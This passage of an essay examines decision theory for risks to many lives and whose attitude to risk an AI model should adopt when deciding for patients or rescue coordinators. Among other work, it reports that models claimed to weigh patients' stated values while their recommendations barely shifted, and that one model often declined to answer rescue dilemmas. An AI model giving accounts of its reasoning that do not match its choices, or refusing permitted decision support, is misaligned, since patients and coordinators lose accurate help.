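Each threat has about 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal first with the one that could kill about two-thirds of the American population, because he thinks that loss would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

Yet sometimes it is better for people to share a risk. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will be left grieving for the others. By contrast, the American president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

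These examples show that the number of deaths isn't the only thing that matters, but not that each death counts for more when many happen together. A risk-neutral official can add the harm of bereavement or social collapse to each outcome and then take the average. If a collapse would kill more people, the expected total should already include those deaths.

A stricter form of catastrophe aversion gives extra weight to the deaths themselves when they occur together, for example by counting d deaths in one accident as d^γ, with γ above 1. If γ is 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 251 separate deaths. A regulator who followed this rule would let 250 people die separately to prevent the accident. That is hard to justify to the 250, each of whom loses as much as any victim of the accident would.

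Regulators differ in how they treat catastrophes. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum, so it is neutral about catastrophes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's sum was about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Some European regulators instead limit how often accidents of each size may happen. These limits are catastrophe-averse if the permitted frequency falls faster than the death toll rises. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

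### What people say in surveys

Most surveys don't show that the public especially fears large disasters, though regulators have sometimes assumed it does. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from hypothetical choices about human lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the more catastrophic option, in three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and the other three were mixed. Of 222 people asked about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

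One of the three exceptions tested a comparison like Keeney's. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and a separate small risk to everyone in it. When the group had 100 members, 100 of 118 respondents chose the certain death. If everyone was equally likely to be that person, the risks were equal under both options, so this choice shows a dislike of multiple deaths and sacrifices no fairness. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks.

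Many of the answers may reflect concern for fairness instead of an attitude to disasters. In one survey, a health officer could give 100 islanders equal doses of a serum, leaving each with a 10 percent risk of dying, or give it all to 50 of them, leaving those 50 with a 5 percent risk and the rest with 15 percent. Both plans meant 10 expected deaths, and all but one of 53 people chose equal doses. That choice counts as accepting catastrophe because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3 deaths instead of 2.96. But the difference is so small that hardly anyone can have chosen on that basis.

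The wording of the question also affects the results. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70 percent chose the gamble in every version, but he described the outcomes as deaths, which makes people more willing to gamble. When James Druckman stated both the deaths and the survivors in the outbreak problem, 43 percent chose the sure option, so a small majority still gambled even though the gamble saved no more people on average.

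People's preferences also depend on the type of danger. Respondents in one survey wanted to avoid large nuclear accidents in particular, while those in another cared more about how often fatal road accidents happened than how many people each one killed. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains some of this, and that people also become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow. Neither is a good reason for an official to value some lives less than others, so the surveys are weak evidence about what to do.

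### Tiny chances of enormous rescues

If every life counts the same, any chance of saving lives, however small, can outweigh saving some for certain if it would save enough people. Suppose a billion people have a fatal infection. Officials can save 100 of them for certain, or try a drug with a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all. The drug saves 1,000 people on average, so a risk-neutral official chooses it and almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to accept such gambles however small the chance.

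The argument from everyone's chances supports the official. If the 100 are chosen by lot, each infected person has a 1 in 10 million chance of living. The drug gives each of them a 1 in a million chance, which is ten times better. Anyone who rejects the drug chooses a plan that is worse for all one billion people. The earlier argument from a series of coin flips reaches the same conclusion, because each step seems acceptable and the independence axiom joins them.

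About 8 billion people are alive today, which limits how far this can go. A gamble with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of success can't save more of them on average than saving one person for certain. The limit disappears if the official also counts people who might live in the future, of whom there could be trillions. Ex-Ante Pareto then gives less support, because many of these people will never exist if the gamble fails, and it is unclear whether a chance of existing makes a prospect better for them.

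Without a limit, the St. Petersburg game also becomes a problem. If the number of people saved could keep doubling with each toss without end, the game would be worth more than any number it could actually save. Whatever the result, the official would want to give up the people saved to play again.

Doubtful evidence is a good reason to be wary of tiny probabilities. Officials can check an estimate of 40 percent against earlier outbreaks, but no record could show whether a chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. Anyone who promised to save enough people could also manipulate an official who took such figures at face value. But these are reasons to assign lower probabilities to extravagant claims, which a risk-neutral official can do. If a promise to save ten times as many people is at most a tenth as likely to be true, the larger promise does not increase the expected number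 of lives saved.

Someone who still wants to avoid fanaticism could treat every probability below a cut-off as zero. With a cut-off of one in 500,000, the official would save the 100 people. But they would also ignore Sunstein's one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, even if preventing it cost almost nothing. The result also depends on how officials group their decisions. If they face a million independent threats of that kind, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will happen, yet an official who considers each threat separately would ignore them all.

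Decision-makers can neglect unlikely catastrophes even without a probability cut-off. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, argue that formal utility maximisation can fail to prevent catastrophes that would be cheap to avoid, because the most it justifies spending falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability.

The other way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the value of saving lives. Suppose saving n people is worth n/(n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 100 people for certain is then worth about 0.0001, while a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number is worth less than 0.000001, so the official saves the 100. But saving a million people for certain is worth 0.5, so the official would choose that over a 49 percent chance of saving all 8 billion people alive. Raising the cap doesn't help, because once saving some number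 of people for certain is worth half the maximum, the official must refuse every gamble with less than an even chance of success, however many people it could save.

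## Whose attitude to risk should a model adopt when it decides for others?

When a decision affects one patient whose attitude to risk is clear, a model should usually follow it. No single person's attitude has the same authority when a decision affects many people, and the best policy then depends partly on how many similar decisions the model will make. The evidence comes mostly from studies of people choosing for others and from philosophical arguments about rescues, driving and investment, with very little from tests of models.

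At least five attitudes to risk could guide the choice: the user's, that of the people at risk, the developer's, society's, or a default fixed in advance. Two invented cases show how these can lead to different choices.

In the first case, a daughter asks a model which treatment her unconscious father should have. A drug would give him six more years. An operation has a 60 percent chance of giving him 15 years and a 40 percent chance of killing him, for an average of nine years. In the second case, a relief coordinator faces a flood that threatens 600 people. Boats can rescue 200 of them, chosen by lot. Or the crews can try to repair a dam instead, with a 40 percent chance of saving everyone and a 60 percent chance of saving nobody.

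| Whose attitude | Father's treatment | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| User | Operation, if the daughter is bold | Boats, if the coordinator dreads saving nobody |
| People at risk | Drug, if the father has always avoided gambles | Repair, which gives each resident a 40% chance of living instead of 33% |
| Developer | Operation, which gives more years in total over many patients | Repair, which saves more people over many floods |
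| Society | Operation, if the health service wants the most years for its money | Boats, if the country most wants part of the town to survive |
| Cautious default | Drug | Boats if applied to the total, repair if applied to each resident |

The father's own attitude to risk matters because he could get a middling outcome, six years, instead of gambling between the best and worst outcomes. In the flood, as with the scarce medicine, even the most cautious person prefers the higher chance of living.

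### Proxy or tool

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to think about AI agents, which act with little supervision. A proxy represents its user and should take the risks that the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, and its developer sets or limits its attitude to risk. Pension providers limit their customers' choices in a similar way when they offer cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios but none that holds only shares.

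Which view fits depends on why people care about risk. Someone may avoid gambles only because caution seems the best way to get what they want, in which case a tool that gets it by taking more risk does them no harm. But someone may also object to the risk itself, and then they have a complaint even if the gamble pays off. A father who objects to the risk itself could resent the operation even after living the full 15 years.

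The proxy view is most convincing when users are deciding about their own lives. The daughter's willingness to take risks doesn't have the same authority, because she isn't the one who might die, though she may know best what her father would want. The coordinator isn't at risk either. In both cases, following the user would let one person's attitude to risk determine what happens to someone else.

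Developers have options between a pure proxy for the user and a single fixed attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven levels of control, including an agent that follows the user's attitude within limits, one that starts from a default and adjusts partway toward the user's attitude, and one whose caution depends on the stakes.

### Can a model learn someone's attitude?

A proxy has to know how much risk its user would take. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that developers can find this out by fitting a formal theory, such as expected utility, Buchak's rule or prospect theory, to a person's choices. Experimental results conflict on which theory describes people best, and different people seem to fit different theories. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Answers to hypothetical gambles also predict real choices poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues put more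 trust in actual behaviour and in people's general descriptions of how much risk they take, although these descriptions are coarse.

This is a particular problem for choices about lives, since hardly anyone has a record of choosing between rescue plans. The father's past medical decisions would be better evidence than his answers about coin flips for money. Even when there is a good record, a person's short-term and long-term attitudes to risk can conflict. An investor who always chooses the safe option will probably retire with less money, which a cautious person may also want to avoid.

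A model may not follow a patient's attitude to risk even when told what it is. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, either with no stated preference or with one of twelve statements about what the patient valued. The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement |
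|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Statements about tolerance for risk had the largest effect, at about 1.2 points. The models always reported considering the patient's values, but their ratings often moved little, and Gemini's moved in the expected direction only 62.5 percent of the time. The boldest and most cautious models started 1.5 points apart, which was more than any model's average shift. The advice a patient gets could therefore depend more on which model the clinic uses than on what the patient says. But this was a small pilot with one answer per condition. The models also rated their own recommendations, and an aggressive treatment isn't always the riskier one.

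### Playing safe on someone else's behalf

Often nobody knows the attitude to risk of the person affected. For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" (quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues). In effect, the decision-maker may take only the risks that every reasonable attitude would allow. If the person's real attitude is known, the decision-maker should follow it instead.

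Buchak gives the example of a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. The example rests on the idea that a bad result needs more justification than a missed benefit.

The rule doesn't forbid all gambles. Suppose that reasonable attitudes run from risk neutrality to the cautious function r(p) = p² in Buchak's theory, and that nobody knows the father's. The operation is better than the drug for the most cautious reasonable patient if

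p² × 15 > 6

which requires a chance of success above 63 percent. At 60 percent the model should recommend the drug, and at 70 percent the operation. A risk-neutral adviser would recommend the operation at anything above 40 percent.

The required chance of success depends on which risk attitudes count as reasonable. If the limit were r(p) = p³, the operation would need a 74 percent chance of success. The rule gives no method for setting that limit.

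Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the default counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser was too cautious may miss returns they would gladly have taken a risk for. Likewise, a bold father who gets the drug loses three years on average. Being too cautious and being too bold are both errors, like a medical test's false alarms and missed cases. Which is worse depends on how much harm each does, and assuming that being too bold is always worse is already risk-averse.

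The default also becomes ambiguous when many lives are at stake. If the model applies r(p) = p² to the total saved in the flood, it values the repair at 0.16 × 600 = 96 lives and should send the boats. But sending the boats gives every resident a lower chance of surviving than the repair would, whereas the driver who mends the seatbelts makes each passenger safer. Here the cautious default seems to protect the decision-maker from an outcome with no survivors while leaving the residents worse off.

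Buchak also uses the default in a wider theory about how to distribute benefits between people. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* makes a similar objection to that theory, that her method can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the theory's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. These criticisms matter less for a single patient, but in a talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for one person is closely linked to distributing benefits and burdens among many.

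### Do people take fewer risks for others?

If people were generally more careful with others than with themselves, that would suggest that the cautious default is part of ordinary morality. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. The result depended on the kind of decision:

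| Kind of decision | Studies | Difference when choosing for others, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 (more risk) |
| Money | 31 | 0.04 (no clear difference) |
| Medical | 11 | −0.30 (less risk) |

The medical result fits Buchak's default, but the effect is small, and it falls to 0.19 after an adjustment for studies that may be missing. The choices were hypothetical. None of the medical studies asked people to decide for a group, so they don't show how anyone would choose for 600 flood victims.

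The extra caution also doesn't seem to come from trying to follow the other person's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more for someone else than for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person had similar preferences. One explanation for doctors' caution is accountability, since earlier research found that they chose more conservatively for patients because they feared legal consequences. That fear doesn't give a model a good reason to be similarly cautious.

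*Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* suggests that expected value may be the easiest criterion to justify when a decision-maker knows little about other people's preferences. However, not all models choose by expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 more risk-averse than other leading models.

### One decision or a thousand

A developer who trains a model settles how it will choose in every dramatic rescue it faces, whereas an official may face only one in a career. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem, because an artificial agent may act for the individual user or for the people who control many agents at once, and the two may have good reason to choose differently.

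Thoma's example is a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain at one accident or take a 50 percent chance of saving three at another. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle 100 independent cases like this in advance. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always gambling would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonably cautious for the designer to choose the certain rescue.

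The flood gives the same result with more cases. In a single flood, the number saved by the repair has a standard deviation of

600 × √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 294

Over 1,000 independent floods, the average grows by a factor of 1,000, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √1,000, or about 31.6. The total is therefore 240,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9,300. The boats would save exactly 200,000, which is more than four standard deviations below that average.

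| Independent floods | Saved by the boats | Average saved by the repair | Chance that the repair saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 240 | 60% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 38% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 | Less than 0.001% |

Even a risk-averse designer can prefer the repair. A designer with r(p) = p² values a single repair at 96 lives and refuses it, but values the thousand repairs together at about 235,000 lives, because the total number saved is so predictable. The designer would therefore give opposite instructions depending on whether they apply this attitude to each flood separately or to all of them together.

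This argument depends on the cases being independent. If one possible hidden flaw in the repair method determines whether all the repairs succeed or all fail, there is a 40 percent chance of saving 600,000 people and a 60 percent chance of saving nobody. The average is still 240,000, but the designer has no more protection against disaster than someone facing a single flood, and a cautious designer would choose the boats again. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two floods would raise the standard deviation from 9,300 to about 93,000.

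Copies of a model are especially likely to share mistakes. If the model always estimates a 40 percent chance of success when the true chance is 30 percent, the repairs would save about 180,000 people, 20,000 fewer than the boats. Repeating the choice would make that loss almost certain instead of averaging it out.

The argument also doesn't help with a decision made only once, such as how to respond to a new pandemic. Smaller decisions can't balance out a single one that puts millions of lives at risk. A risk-neutral choice might still be right, but it would need a different defence, such as Harsanyi's theorem.

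Thoma sees serious problems with both approaches. If designers respect each user's caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they impose risk neutrality, companies or governments will control choices that used to belong to individuals, and users may have to live with results they would never have risked. She also thinks it is unfair to hold users or designers responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position, which is a problem for the popular idea that they share responsibility.

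The designer's position seems stronger in the flood than in the father's case. In the flood, the repair policy saves more people and gives each resident a better chance of survival. In the father's case, always operating would produce more years of life in total but would kill 40 percent of the patients. Some of them would have preferred six certain years, and the years that other patients gain do not compensate them.

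### What developers owe the people at risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. A developer who releases an agent without testing what risks it takes is negligent, and one who knows the risks are unreasonable and releases it anyway is reckless. They conclude that developers should test agents with different attitudes to risk, publish their track records and refuse to copy a user's attitude when doing so would endanger others.

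An instruction to be cautious needs to specify which outcome to be cautious about, because caution about one outcome can mean recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. An instruction to a medical model would similarly need to specify whether to be cautious about the patient's death, side effects or an unnecessary operation.

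The report by Clatterbuck and colleagues, which OpenAI funded, also gives some weight to developers' own attitudes to risk, because developers may be partly responsible for what their agents do. This reason is weaker when lives are at stake. The report notes that people are more likely to get compensation for actual losses than for missed opportunities. A developer that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer an overcautious model even when a bolder one would save more people. Public guidance on when a model should accept fewer expected survivors in return for certainty would let outsiders judge whether that caution serves patients or the company.

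### Risks that duty rules out

Under each of these approaches, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues, mainly on safety grounds, for training AI systems with limits that no benefit can override, such as a ban on killing. A system that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is far more likely to have the wrong goals than a good reason, so a ban would usually improve its behaviour.

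Barrington acknowledges that such limits are hard to apply to probabilities. A ban on certain killings alone would permit terrible risks, while a ban on every risk of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket. The proposed solution has three steps:

1. Calculate how serious each option's violations of duty would be on average, for example the expected number of killings.
2. Round that figure to the nearest multiple of some unit, which depends on the context, and choose the option with the least serious rounded violation.
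3. If options tie, choose the one with the higher expected value.

Rounding small expected harms to zero avoids a problem with ignoring all small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people still counts because it means 1,000 expected killings.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose the unit is one killing and a vaccine kills one in ten million recipients. In a city of a million people, the expected number of killings is 0.1, which rounds to zero, so the benefits can justify the vaccine. In a country of 50 million, the expected number is five, so the rule forbids the vaccine no matter how many lives it would save. Using a larger unit for larger populations would prevent this, but then whoever picks the unit is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

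Small risks can also add up. An agent could split one certain killing into many acts, each with a risk small enough to round to zero. Barrington suggests that an agent round more finely once it has taken some risk. For a model that runs as thousands of copies, this would require tracking the risk taken by all of them, which raises the moral proxy problem again.

The rule can also violate the sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber comes up, firing would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save. He therefore shouldn't fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, and has no reason to fire if he knows it is empty. But if he doesn't know, and a 1 percent risk rounds to zero, the lives he might save can justify firing.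 Barrington accepts the violation and denies that it makes such a system irrational.

A ban on killing doesn't make a model cautious about lives in general. Neither plan in the flood example kills anyone, so the ban permits both, and expected value favours the repair. If the repair meant flooding an occupied farmhouse, the ban would rule it out, even with a 40 percent chance of saving 600 people.

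### Asking, explaining or declining

A model can often avoid imposing any attitude to risk by setting out the options and leaving the choice to someone with the authority to make it. For the father, it could describe the chances of survival and death under each treatment and ask the daughter for his certainty equivalent, the fewest certain years he would have accepted in place of the operation. If she says five, he would prefer the drug, which offers six, and if she says eight, he would prefer the operation. The question directs her attention to his attitude rather than her own.

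Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that agents could also check in after a bad result, for example by telling the user that the result had a 20 percent chance and asking whether to keep making such decisions. This is more informative than asking users to rate results, because results depend partly on luck. Checking in afterward suits an agent that books flights, but it comes too late when the bad result is a death.

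Asking the coordinator about their attitude to risk can lead to more deaths if people are in danger while the model waits. Suppose that the chance of repairing the dam falls by one percentage point every ten minutes. Each ten-minute delay then lowers the average number of people the repair would save by six. After 70 minutes that average is 198, which is fewer than the boats would save. The question is worth the delay only if the answer could change the decision and the coordinator has the right to decide on that basis. If the model declines to answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, the coordinator still has to make the same choice, with less time.

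Handing a decision to a human too late can be worse than not handing it over at all. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact but alerted its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before it. The supervisor was formally in charge but had no realistic chance to act. For emergencies that leave no time for questions, relief agencies and hospitals would have to agree beforehand on the model's attitude to risk, as they do with other triage rules.
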